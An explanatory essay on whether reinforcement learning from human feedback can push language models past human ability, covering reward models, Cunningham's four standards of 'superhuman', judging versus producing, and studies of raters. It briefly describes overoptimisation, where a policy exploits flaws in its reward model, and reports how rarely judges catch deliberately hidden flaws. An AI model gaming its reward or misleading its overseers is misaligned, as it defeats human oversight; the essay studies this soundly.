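# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback can exceed human performance

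## The argument, the training method and the meaning of superhuman

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Chatbot developers have people read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model rates highly. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

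*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to two groups of researchers. In 2011, each group independently proposed that a machine could infer its goal from statements that one behaviour was better than another, without anyone assigning numerical rewards. This was attractive for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. A programmer can specify exactly what counts as winning at chess, but can hardly do the same for a robot helping around the house.

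According to one argument, a model trained with human opinion as its signal can become better than the people who hold those opinions, but only up to a point. It can surpass the people who write example answers, because judging an answer is easier than producing one, but it cannot surpass a panel of expert judges. Whether this is right depends on what the training does and on which of at least four meanings of "superhuman" is used.

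### How the training works

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, mostly from the internet. At this stage, called pretraining, it continues text and does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a large model that had only been pretrained supplied the right name and then continued with fragments about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A model that had gone through the later stages of training answered in two sentences.

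The first of those later stages is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. People called demonstrators write replies to a range of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of those replies. The objective is still next-word prediction, now applied to carefully chosen text.

Next come the comparisons. Raters see two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose the best, or put them in order. Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It is usually a copy of the imitation-trained model with a new final layer, so that it gives a single number, the reward r, for any pair of prompt and answer. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links the numbers to the choices:

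P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that the rater picks A is one half. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is 1 point higher, and to 0.95 if it is 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice. When A leads by 2 points and the rater picks A, the loss is about 0.13 and the rewards change little. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 2.13, and the update raises B's reward relative to A's.

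The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, and no point on the scale marks human-level quality. The size of A's lead reflects how consistently raters choose A, not how much better A is. If 95% of raters prefer an answer because it corrects a spelling mistake, its fitted lead is about 2.9 points. If 75% prefer an answer because its reasoning is sounder, and the rest don't notice, the lead is about 1.1. Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer and include that in the loss. Lambert reports that Meta did this for its Llama 2 models, then dropped the extra term for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank.

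In the last stage the model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In this role the model goes by the name of the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that produces actions. No person reads most of these answers. To keep the policy from wandering off, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise, averaged over the policy's answers, is

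r(answer) − β · log( π(answer) / π_start(answer) )

π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, π_start(answer) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is a number that the developers choose. (The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence the common name "KL penalty".) If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from answers like those the raters compared. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, so a policy trained too hard against it can gain reward while the true quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

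In this last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own answers instead of copying a demonstrator's, and people contribute only rankings. Its answers can include ones that no demonstrator wrote or would have thought of. Lambert describes the difference as one between teaching a specific response and teaching what a better response looks like. If RLHF can make a model better than the people who taught it, it does so at this stage.

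### The argument in five premises

Researchers tend to make the claims behind the argument one at a time. Put in order, as a reconstruction that belongs to no single author, they run:

1. A model that imitates demonstrators reaches the demonstrators' level and stops there.
2. People are better at discrimination, telling a good answer from a worse one, than at generation, producing a good answer themselves.
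3. A model trained on people's judgements can therefore reach the judge's level, which lies above the demonstrator's.
4. Combining many raters cancels some of their individual errors, so the model can reach the level of a panel, which lies above that of a single judge.
5. The training data contains no information about quality beyond the panel's verdicts, so training on it cannot take the model any higher.

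Kaufmann and colleagues write that inferring goals from demonstrations "struggles to outperform the demonstrator". Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, derives a stronger result from a simple mathematical model. Suppose one person writes down everything she has observed, and a computer with the same prior assumptions learns to predict her answers. The computer then answers every question exactly as she would, mistakes included. In the same model, however, the computer can do better than people in two cases. If people's answers contain random noise, a computer that learns the average answer has less noise than they do. If two people have observed different things and each writes down what they know, the computer does better than both. The premise that an imitator cannot outperform its demonstrators is therefore rather doubtful when it learns from many people,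 though it is sound when it learns from only one.

The gap between discrimination and generation is the part of the argument that practitioners seem most willing to assume. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces the rise of human feedback to the observation that people can often recognise a good output even when nobody can write down what makes it good. Kaufmann and colleagues add that feedback is much easier to give than a demonstration, and that the person giving it need not perform near the optimum.

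It is less obvious why there should be a gap between judging and producing, since the same person does both. Cunningham attributes it to tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge but cannot inspect or state. For a numerical version of his formal treatment, let a poem have three features, each either present (+1) or absent (−1), and let its quality be 3 times the first, plus 2 times the second, minus the third. A reader's responses to poems follow this formula exactly. When she writes, though, she has only her conscious theory of poetry to go on, which counts the second feature as a fault. She includes the first feature, leaves out the other two, and gets a poem of quality 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. A reward model that fits her verdicts on enough poems recovers the weights she responds to. A policy trained against it includes the first two features and leaves out the third, for a quality of 3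 + 2 + 1 = 6. This poem is far better than any she could write, even though all the information used to produce it came from her.

The same example shows the ceiling if the reader is wrong about the third feature, which in truth adds 1 to a poem's quality. The policy still leaves it out, so its poem is worth 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, while the best possible poem is worth 6. More comparisons from this reader will not close the gap. A panel might, if other members see the merit of the third feature. But if every reader makes the same mistake, a larger panel only reinforces the error in the reward model.

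The example also shows that "the judge's level" must mean the quality of the output the judge would pick from everything the policy can produce, not the quality of the judge's own work, which was 2. That output can be very good. A judge who always recognises a correct answer sets no ceiling short of perfection, even if the judge could never have found one. The argument applies only where judges make mistakes, and there it is a claim about which mistakes survive.

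Panels remove mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but the field has been slow to check how much real raters' mistakes differ. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, all uses of human feedback assume that suitably combined judgements make a valid training signal, yet a review of the major RLHF papers found that most of their methodology sections reported no statistics on agreement between raters. Those statistics are necessary for checking but not sufficient, since raters can agree because they are right or because they share an error.

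In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper and colleagues (2023) divide the problems with raters into tractable and fundamental ones. The tractable problems include careless mistakes, harmful biases and a lack of information that the model had. The fundamental ones include people's inability to evaluate performance on difficult tasks, and the paper concludes that solving this would mean giving up human feedback in the way RLHF uses it. This division fits the argument well, because a panel can reduce the effect of careless mistakes but cannot supply an ability that all its members lack.

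The remaining claim, from which the ceiling follows, is that the training data contains nothing better than the panel's verdicts. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, also assert such a ceiling. The claim is close to a truism when applied to the comparisons, but much shakier when applied to the finished model, because the comparisons are a small part of what the model learned from. The policy starts from a network trained on far more text than any rater has read. Lambert describes an "elicitation" view of the later training stages, in which they mostly draw out abilities acquired in pretraining, although he thinks this view fits light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones now used for the strongest models. To the extent that it holds, raters only have to notice when the policy is using an ability, which may take much less skill than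 supplying it.

### Karpathy's two posts of 2024

The best-known informal statements of these ideas are two posts by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had also led AI work at Tesla. In August 2024 he published *RLHF is just barely RL*, which compares RLHF unfavourably with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo played games, received a reward for winning them, and became stronger than the best human players. Karpathy described how its developers would have trained it with RLHF instead. They would have shown people pairs of board positions, asked which they preferred, and collected perhaps 100,000 such comparisons. They would then have trained a reward model to predict these judgements, which he called a "vibe check", and trained the program to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

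He expected this to fail for two reasons. The first was that people's impressions of a position are a poor proxy for winning. The second, which he thought worse, was that the program would soon find positions that were unlike any in the comparisons and that the reward model happened to score very highly. In language models, he had in mind outputs such as the word "the" repeated over and over, which a reward model can for some reason rate as excellent. Adding such examples to the training data removes them, but others appear. He therefore advised stopping after some hundreds or thousands of updates.

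Nobody had run the Go experiment, so it is an illustration, not a result. It also combines two failures that affect the argument differently. Misleading impressions would limit the program to the ceiling set by the panel's judgment, even if the reward model reproduced human opinion perfectly. A reward model that breaks down on strange positions no longer reproduces human opinion, and it can leave the policy well below the panel. AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol illustrates the ceiling. AlphaGo played a move that its own network gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Strong players later called it brilliant, but a panel asked for its opinion on the spot might well have rated it poorly.

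Karpathy still thought RLHF useful, and his favourite explanation was the gap between generating and discriminating. An average rater would struggle to write a poem about paperclips but can pick a good one from a few candidates. Notes on his talk *State of GPT* (2023) record the same explanation as a hypothesis for why people preferred models trained with RLHF to models that had only imitated demonstrators. It was still a hypothesis in 2024, and the paperclip example rests on intuition about raters rather than measurement.

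Karpathy wrote in the August post that nobody had yet convincingly achieved "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at scale. That remark is now dated, because within months developers were training models on verifiable rewards, which are signals from a check that needs no human opinion, such as a set of software tests or a known answer to a mathematics problem. In April 2026 Karpathy explained that some domains are easily amenable to reinforcement learning because they have such rewards, giving unit tests that pass or fail as an example and writing as a contrast (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument about panels therefore concerns the part of training in which opinion is the only check available.

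Karpathy's other post, from later in 2024, criticized the habit of treating a chatbot as an oracle. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means* reports that he told people they were really asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". A model asked for the top ten sights in Amsterdam answers much as the people who wrote its training examples answered similar questions. If asked how to run a government, it gives roughly the answer one would get from "Mary from Ohio" if she were paid ten dollars for half an hour's research and had to follow a hundred pages of the company's instructions.

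He immediately qualified this. Companies hire physicians to answer medical questions and leading mathematicians to answer mathematical ones, and the model learns to simulate these experts where it has seen enough examples. He thought this did not guarantee an expert's answer, but that the answers were usually better than an average internet user's.

This describes imitation, and it leaves out what his own paperclip poem shows, which is that in RLHF the labeller's choices can make the model write better than the labeller does. Even for imitation, "average" is ambiguous. Cunningham points out that a model which predicts the typical answer to each question will write about water like a hydrologist, about bugs like an entomologist and about astrology like an astrologer, because those are the people who write about these subjects. A model can be average among the people who write about each topic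 and still know more overall than any of them. Whether that counts as superhuman depends on the standard.

### Four standards for "superhuman"

Cunningham distinguishes four, which he calls weak, medium, strong and super-strong. Let a be the correct answer to a question, m the model's answer, and h_i the answer of person i out of n people, and let E stand for the average over all questions. In each case the model's mean squared error, E[(a − m)²], must be no larger than a human benchmark:

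- Weak: the error of the average person, (1/n) · Σ E[(a − h_i)²].
- Medium: the error of the averaged answer, E[(a − (1/n) · Σ h_i)²].
- Strong: the error of the best person overall, the smallest of the E[(a − h_i)²].
- Super-strong: the error that remains if, on every question separately, one takes the answer of whoever did best on it, E[smallest (a − h_i)²].

An example with two people and two questions shows how much these standards can differ. Anna's answer is too high by 1 on the first question and too low by 5 on the second. Ben's is too low by 5 on the first and too high by 1 on the second. Each has a mean squared error of (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The average of their answers is too low by 2 on both questions, so its mean squared error is 4. Taking Anna's answer on the first question and Ben's on the second gives an error of 1. A model with an error of 4 matches the averaged answer and easily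 beats both people, but it falls short of the super-strong standard.

In another case, the four errors are the same but different people make them, so that Anna is too high by 1 on both questions and Ben is too low by 5 on both.

| Standard | Anna +1, −5; Ben −5, +1 | Anna +1, +1; Ben −5, −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: average person | 13 | 13 |
| Medium: averaged answer | 4 | 4 |
| Strong: best person | 13 | 1 |
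| Super-strong: best person on each question | 1 | 1 |

The model's error is still 4, but Anna's is now smaller. This is why, as Cunningham notes, nobody can rank the medium and strong standards in general. The averaged answer tends to beat the best individual when expertise is spread across the group, but it is worse than the best individual's answer when that person knows more than everyone else.

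Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily meet every standard except the super-strong one. To meet that one, he argues, a model must combine what different people know, bring better prior assumptions than theirs, or exploit their tacit knowledge. But averaging alone can sometimes beat the best individual answer, if people's errors fall on both sides of the truth. If Anna's answer to a question is too high by 3 and Ben's is too low by 3, their average is exactly right, and a model that only averaged would beat them both. If Anna's is too high by 3 and Ben's is too high by 5, the average is too high by 4, which is worse than Anna's answer.

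The panel in the argument corresponds to the medium standard. Raters who choose between two outputs vote instead of averaging numbers, but the same four benchmarks apply, with the share of wrong choices replacing squared error. So the conclusion that RLHF can't outperform a panel doesn't settle whether a model can beat the best living expert. Two people may agree on the facts but disagree about whether RLHF is superhuman, because one requires a model to outdo the panel and the other only requires it to outdo each member. It also matters who sits on the panel. Cunningham observes that when computers beat people on tests of language understanding, the people are sometimes amateurs while the answer key comes from experts.

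### Jokes and diagnoses

All four standards assume a correct answer, a, from which people's answers can deviate. For some tasks, though, what people think determines the correct answer. Cunningham's examples are the meaning of a sentence, which is what readers generally take it to mean, and content moderation, where the right decision is by definition the majority vote of the raters or the considered view of a senior employee. A model cannot outperform the panel on these tasks, because the panel's verdict defines the correct answer and so has zero error. The model can still outperform individual raters, who sometimes disagree with the majority.

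Whether a joke is funny is also a matter of opinion, but writing a joke differs from judging one. A joke is funny if the audience laughs, but the audience cannot write it, and no comedian can reliably write the joke that this audience would find funniest. A model that had learned the audience's reactions well enough could in principle write funnier material than any living comedian, and the audience would confirm it by laughing. The panel's judgment still limits the model here, but the limit does not matter because there is no higher standard for what is funny. The same is true of a poem about paperclips, if the goal is a poem that readers like.

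A patient either has a disease or does not, whatever specialists believe, and a biopsy may show that five specialists who agreed on a diagnosis were all wrong. A model trained on their diagnoses learns their shared error. In such tasks, the ceiling set by human judgment keeps the model from a useful gain in accuracy.

Scoring a model against human labels can also hide superhuman performance. If specialists mislabel 5 scans in every 100, a model that reads all 100 correctly scores only 95. Cunningham makes this point about image and speech recognition benchmarks, many of which treat human labels as the truth, so nobody would know if a computer did better than the people who labelled them. He suggests getting the truth from another source, for instance by taking new photographs of actual dogs or blurring old photographs whose content is already clear, and then testing both people and machines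 on these images.

Most requests to a chatbot mix the two kinds of task. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a vague question about a failed software installation, telling a joke, or rewriting some Java code in Python. Two of these can be checked without a rater's opinion, by running the Python code against its tests and by trying the installation advice on the user's machine. A summary is harder to score because readers decide whether it is pleasant to read, but their opinion has no bearing on whether it misreports the article. A rater comparing two summaries gives a single verdict that covers both qualities, so the reward model gets no information about which one decided it. If a fluent summary wins despite an error, the training data records a preference for the error.

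How much the ceiling matters therefore depends on what developers use RLHF for. Lambert says RLHF mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability, and assigns tasks with checkable answers to training on verifiable rewards. If so, RLHF is used mostly where the panel's opinion comes closest to being the truth. The hard cases fall between these two groups, such as medical advice or a long argument about policy, where an answer can be factually wrong but no easy test would catch the error.

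## Checking whether people judge better than they produce

The argument assumes that people judge answers better than they produce them. This is true of a sudoku but not of a signature, which its owner can write in a second and a bank clerk may struggle to verify. Most of what raters judge lies between these two, and how much their judgment adds in those cases depends on how many candidates they choose from, how good those candidates are, and what kind of mistakes the raters make.

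### What a judge gains by choosing

Suppose the quality of a writer's answers follows a normal distribution. If the writer produces 16 answers and a perfect judge picks the best one, that answer will on average be about 1.77 standard deviations above the writer's mean, which is better than 96% of what the writer produces. The gain comes entirely from the judge's choice, since the writer's ability hasn't changed.

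Real judges make mistakes. Let the judge's scores also follow a normal distribution, and let ρ be their correlation with true quality. An answer that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of ρs, because the rest of its score is noise. Picking the highest-scoring of n answers therefore gains, on average,

gain = ρ · m(n)

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 16, m is 1.77, so a judge with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.88. Shown two random answers, this judge picks the better one two times in three. To match the perfect judge's 1.77, the same judge would have to look through nearly 3,000 answers.

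A judge can also fail to tell the best answers apart. For example, a judge might rank answers perfectly up to one standard deviation above average, but choose randomly among those beyond it because they all look equally good.

| Answers to choose from | Perfect judge | Noisy judge (ρ = 0.5) | Judge who cannot rank the best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
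| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

With a handful of answers to choose from, the judge who cannot rank the best ones does almost as well as a perfect judge. As the number of answers grows, that judge's gain levels off at 1.53, the average quality of all answers more than one standard deviation above the mean. The noisy judge does much worse with few answers but better with 1,000. Averaging scores from a panel of noisy judges would raise ρ, but if nobody on a panel could rank the best answers, its gain would also level off at 1.53.

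Selection also fails when none of the answers are good. If each answer has a 10% chance of being correct, a set of 16 has an 81% chance of containing a correct one. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 1.6%, and even a perfect judge will usually have no correct answer to choose. Reinforcement learning eases this limit because each update raises the policy's average, and the next round of answers starts from there. Still, the reward can only strengthen what appears in at least some of the answers.

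In the formula, the gain is positive whenever ρ is positive, so RLHF can work under a weaker condition than the premise. Raters don't have to be fundamentally better at judging than at writing, as long as their verdicts track quality somewhat across the answers the policy produces. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks without a definite right answer, contains a version of the same point. Anyone who can check answers can produce them by proposing candidates and testing each, so the two abilities differ in how much search they require. If the check is only an approximate judgement of quality, selection raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

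### Checking and finding in complexity theory

The theoretical case that people judge better than they produce comes from computer science. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

In complexity theory, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

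Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, applied this to human feedback by replacing the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If H answers each question q itself and a model learns to copy it, the system covers the problems in P. They compare this to supervised learning. If the model instead searches for an answer x and H only rules on it, the system can settle any question of the form "is there an x such that H accepts (q, x)?", which is exactly NP. They compare this to reinforcement learning. A judge who could never have found the answer can thus train a model that does. (A debate between two models in front of the judge goes further still.)

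Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only, and H differs considerably from a human rater. For one thing, H never makes a mistake. Suppose a rater accepts every correct answer and just 1 in 100 wrong ones. If half the candidates are correct, nearly everything the rater accepts is correct. If only one candidate in a million is correct, the rater accepts about 10,000 wrong answers for every correct one. A small error rate therefore does the most damage when correct answers are rare, which is also when checking is supposed to be much easier than finding.

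The idealisation also gives the model unlimited computing power to find x, which no real training run has, and it assumes that the answer comes with everything needed to check it. Irving and colleagues give the example of asking where to go on holiday. If a model answers "Alaska", the rater can't tell from the answer whether a better destination exists. Comparisons help, because a rater who can rank any two destinations will steer the model to the best one without knowing it in advance. But the rater can rank them wrongly for reasons that neither answer mentions. For example, the rater may prefer Bali to Alaska without realising that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time to go there.

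Finally, NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we can't infer from the belief that P and NP differ how many human tasks are like that. For some problems, checking is harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. A judge can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and raters can similarly mark down any answer they can't follow. But they then lose good answers that are hard to follow, and a model that has surpassed its raters is likely to write quite a few of those.

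### Recognition and recall

Psychology offers another reason to expect a gap. Memory researchers distinguish recall, in which a person produces an item, as on an essay question, from recognition, in which the person sees an item and decides whether it is the right one, as on a multiple-choice question. Recall is usually harder because the person has to search memory as well as judge what the search turns up. *Rubric Curriculum RL* sketches a similar argument for creative work such as Karpathy's paperclip poem, where the writer must search a vast space for something both good and new, while the reader only has to judge the finished piece.

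The analogy also suggests a weakness. A rater can recognise a wrong dose in a medical answer because the dose is on the page. If the answer fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, the rater has to recall it unaided. Noticing an omission is therefore closer to producing an answer than to judging one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports the equivalent in language models. When asked to list all the acceptable answers to a question, models left some out without saying so, although judging a given answer was easier.

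### Measurements on language models

Most attempts to measure the gap have used language models, which are cheap to test and don't get tired. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, proposed a way to measure generation, discrimination and critique on one scale. Their models, built at OpenAI, wrote short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. For generation, the researchers measured the quality of a single summary. For discrimination, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, the model wrote a criticism of each summary, a person judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticism.

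Labellers then compared the surviving summary with the original one. A model that cannot tell which summary is better wins 50% of these comparisons, while a perfect model wins 75%. The maximum is not 100% because half the time the better summary is the original, which ties with itself. For a choice among N answers, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

Saunders and colleagues consistently found that models were better at discrimination than generation, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries and 3-SAT logic puzzles, models could pick the better answer more reliably than they could point out what was wrong with the worse one, but on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension test the reverse was true. For summaries, the gap between discrimination and critique stayed about the same as models grew. They concluded that the gaps depend on the task. They also acknowledged that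 labellers set the standard of quality for the summaries, so any flaw that labellers systematically overlooked didn't count.

A later study found much less. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had 14 language models answer questions from four test sets covering school mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and following instructions. Each model wrote four answers to every question. The generation score was the score of one answer picked at random, and the discrimination score was the score of the answer the model chose when it saw all four. If models judge better than they write, the discrimination score should be higher.

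By the paper's count, 54 of 56 tests showed no statistically significant advantage for choosing among a model's own answers over simply answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, got 37.1% of trivia questions right when it simply answered and 20.2% when it chose. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model tested, scored 93.6% on the mathematics problems when answering and 94.3% when choosing. The strongest models showed a small advantage for choosing on nearly every test set, and the advantage tended to grow with capability.

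Some of this is because the answers were hard to choose between. A model that gets 93.6% of problems right can gain at most 6.4 points by choosing among its four answers, and only on problems where those answers differ. The model also produced all four because it gave them high probability, so it tends to rate the wrong ones as plausible when judging. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to different questions, the models were much better at choosing answers than at producing them. The models in the main experiment had also only been prompted to judge, whereas Saunders and colleagues had trained theirs on thousands of human verdicts, which is similar to how reward models are trained.

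Later studies have produced mixed results. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that the models were reliably better at verifying the facts than at stating them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* notes that studies usually find verification easier, but cites a case in which models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at telling which ones were correct.

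*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models can be worse at judging solutions than at producing them. The researchers gave nine leading models solutions to mathematics problems with correct final answers but broken reasoning. They had shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the problem, or replaced the argument with a circular one. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. But when they graded the broken solutions, GPT-5 noticed that something was wrong only 51.6% of the time, and the best grader, Claude Fable 5, 83.4%. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and approved the reasoning.

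These results don't settle whether people judge better than they produce. In these experiments the same network both writes and chooses, so a misconception that leads it to write a wrong answer is also likely to lead it to choose that answer. A rater in RLHF, by contrast, judges answers that someone or something else wrote. Models also learn mostly by producing text, and Jiang and colleagues found clearer advantages for choosing in two models that were pretrained differently, though these models differed in other ways too. The papers by Jiang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues both cite psychological work in which people, unlike the models, find judging easier than producing.

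### Measurements on people

Sun and colleagues also ran their test on people, which makes it one of the few direct comparisons. They recruited 195 American adults with at least a secondary education, who each solved three school-level problems and graded nine solutions to other problems. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems. When grading, they recognised 83.1% of the valid solutions, 80.3% of the solutions with a wrong answer, and 74.5% of those with a right answer but flawed reasoning. Grading took significantly less time than solving.

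By percentage correct, these people judged no better than they produced. Those percentages overstate their skill at judging, because a random guess between "flawless" and "flawed" is right half the time, while a guess at a numerical answer is almost never right. The study does support the claim that judging is quicker.

Judges like these would still be very useful. Suppose one participant writes solutions, 80.8% of them right, and another judges them and discards any that look wrong. The judge keeps 83.1% of the right solutions and 19.7% of the wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 19% to about 5%, even though the judge is no more accurate than the writer. This calculation assumes that the two people's mistakes are independent, and the improvement is smaller if the judge tends to miss the same mistakes the writer makes. It also assumes that a participant's wrong solutions are as easy to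 spot as the ones in the study, which a language model wrote.

Broken solutions with a missing step were the hardest for people, who did little better than chance on them. The contrast between recognition and recall would predict this. Saunders and colleagues similarly found that when labellers could see a model's criticisms of a summary, the criticisms they added were most often about something the summary had left out.

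In the same data, people judged poorly when someone was trying to hide a flaw. Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to detect. Other labellers then looked for flaws, with no time limit and instructions to be thorough. Without help, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Both groups came from the same pool, so this is a fair comparison between producing and judging, and the judges did worse. The task wasn't difficult either, since it took labellers at most about ten minutes.

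Even specialists can miss errors in their own fields. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied PhD-level researchers who checked AI-written research reports in fields from control theory to public health. Each researcher proposed questions on topics where they had published as first author, then picked the three reports they felt most confident about. Huang and colleagues mixed in claims they already knew to be true or false, and told the researchers that full payment depended on hidden tests. The researchers judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the researchers must have missed at least about a quarter of the errors, even if they misjudged every sound claim.

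Checking a single claim can take hours, because it means reading the literature behind it. In later rounds the specialists ruled on disagreements between their verdicts and those of AI systems that supplied evidence, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. But Huang and colleagues didn't ask the specialists to write the reports, and a specialist who needs hours to check one claim might need weeks to write a whole report. The specialists could therefore still be much better at judging reports than at writing them, despite the low score. The score does show that the verdicts used to train a reward model can be poor even when the rater is an expert in the subject.

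### Leike, Christiano and Wentworth

Because the evidence is thin, alignment researchers have long disputed whether people judge better than they produce. The answer matters to them because it bears on whether people can safely hand difficult work to AI systems and check the results. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made the fullest case that people do judge better in his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He notes that spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play, and shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies also assess their employees in a fraction of the time the work takes, and Leike argues that firms doing this would lose out to competitors if the assessments were worthless.

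Leike's best example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike calls incredibly high given how little effort goes into reviewing. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees with the same taste for fashionable topics would also agree, whether or not they were right.

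Leike himself lists exceptions. Dietary supplements are often of poor quality because buyers would need a laboratory to find out what is in them. He is also unsure about computer code that a reviewer is not allowed to run because it might do harm. He writes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described a later, similar experiment at OpenAI, in which people judged whether a model's programs were correct without running or testing them. An AI critic seemed to help on average, but the results were too noisy to be sure, partly, he said, because "humans are not that great at it".

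Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argues that delegated work is easier to judge than to produce. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He accepts that finding a security hole in a large program can be extremely hard, but he thinks the important point is that others can usually confirm the hole once someone points it out. If that holds in general, a judge needs to understand criticisms rather than come up with them.

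John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the claim that people judge better than they produce is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he researched any of the things in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice the flaw when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. Buyers choose among products much as raters choose among answers, and on his account the products end up good only in the respects that buyers check.

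His standard example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It cools part of the room's air and uses the rest to carry heat out through the window. Warm outside air then leaks in to replace it, and the machine has to cool that too. A second hose, which brings in outdoor air to carry off the heat, would solve the problem, yet buyers give single-hose models excellent ratings. Christiano pointed to product tests that had found little difference between the two designs. Wentworth thought it more likely that the testers had made a mistake, and he published both positions in *Preregistration* before running his own test.

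Wentworth reports in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that the second hose helped much less than either man had predicted, at least on the measure they had agreed in advance. He adds that this measure mostly failed to capture what he wanted to measure, and that other data from the test, analysed afterwards, give a more accurate picture. The episode supports his general view, because two careful people with a thermometer and a written plan struggled to establish how good a household appliance was. It supports his example less well, because the flaw that was supposed to show how much buyers miss looked smaller in the agreed test than it had in theory.

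The discussion under Wentworth's post includes a cleaner case from software, in which a company pays a contractor to write part of an app in C. The company wants to know that the code does what it should and has no security holes. Tools exist for proving this, but stating precisely what the code should do can take as much work as writing it. One commenter adds that a programmer who writes the code can stick to techniques they understand, whereas a reviewer has to deal with whatever the contractor chose to do. Christiano's point about confirming holes doesn't quite answer this, because confirming one hole is easy but doesn't show that there are no others.

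Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. Christiano claims that judging something takes less skill or effort than making it, while Wentworth's examples show that people often judge poorly in absolute terms. Both can be true, since a shopper can overlook most of a refrigerator's faults and still choose a far better one than they could build. Whether RLHF can train a model to outperform its demonstrators depends on Christiano's claim, and he and Leike have the better case for most everyday tasks. Wentworth's claim affects how far the model can surpass them.

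Another comment on the post distinguishes between a reviewer who can't tell whether a piece of work is right and one who is confident that it is right but mistaken. The first case is fairly harmless, because the reviewer can reject the work or ask for an explanation. In the second, the reviewer approves the mistake. The commenter thought this was rare with a good reviewer, but labellers scored 27% on deliberately misleading summaries, which suggests that it is not rare when the writer is trying to mislead.

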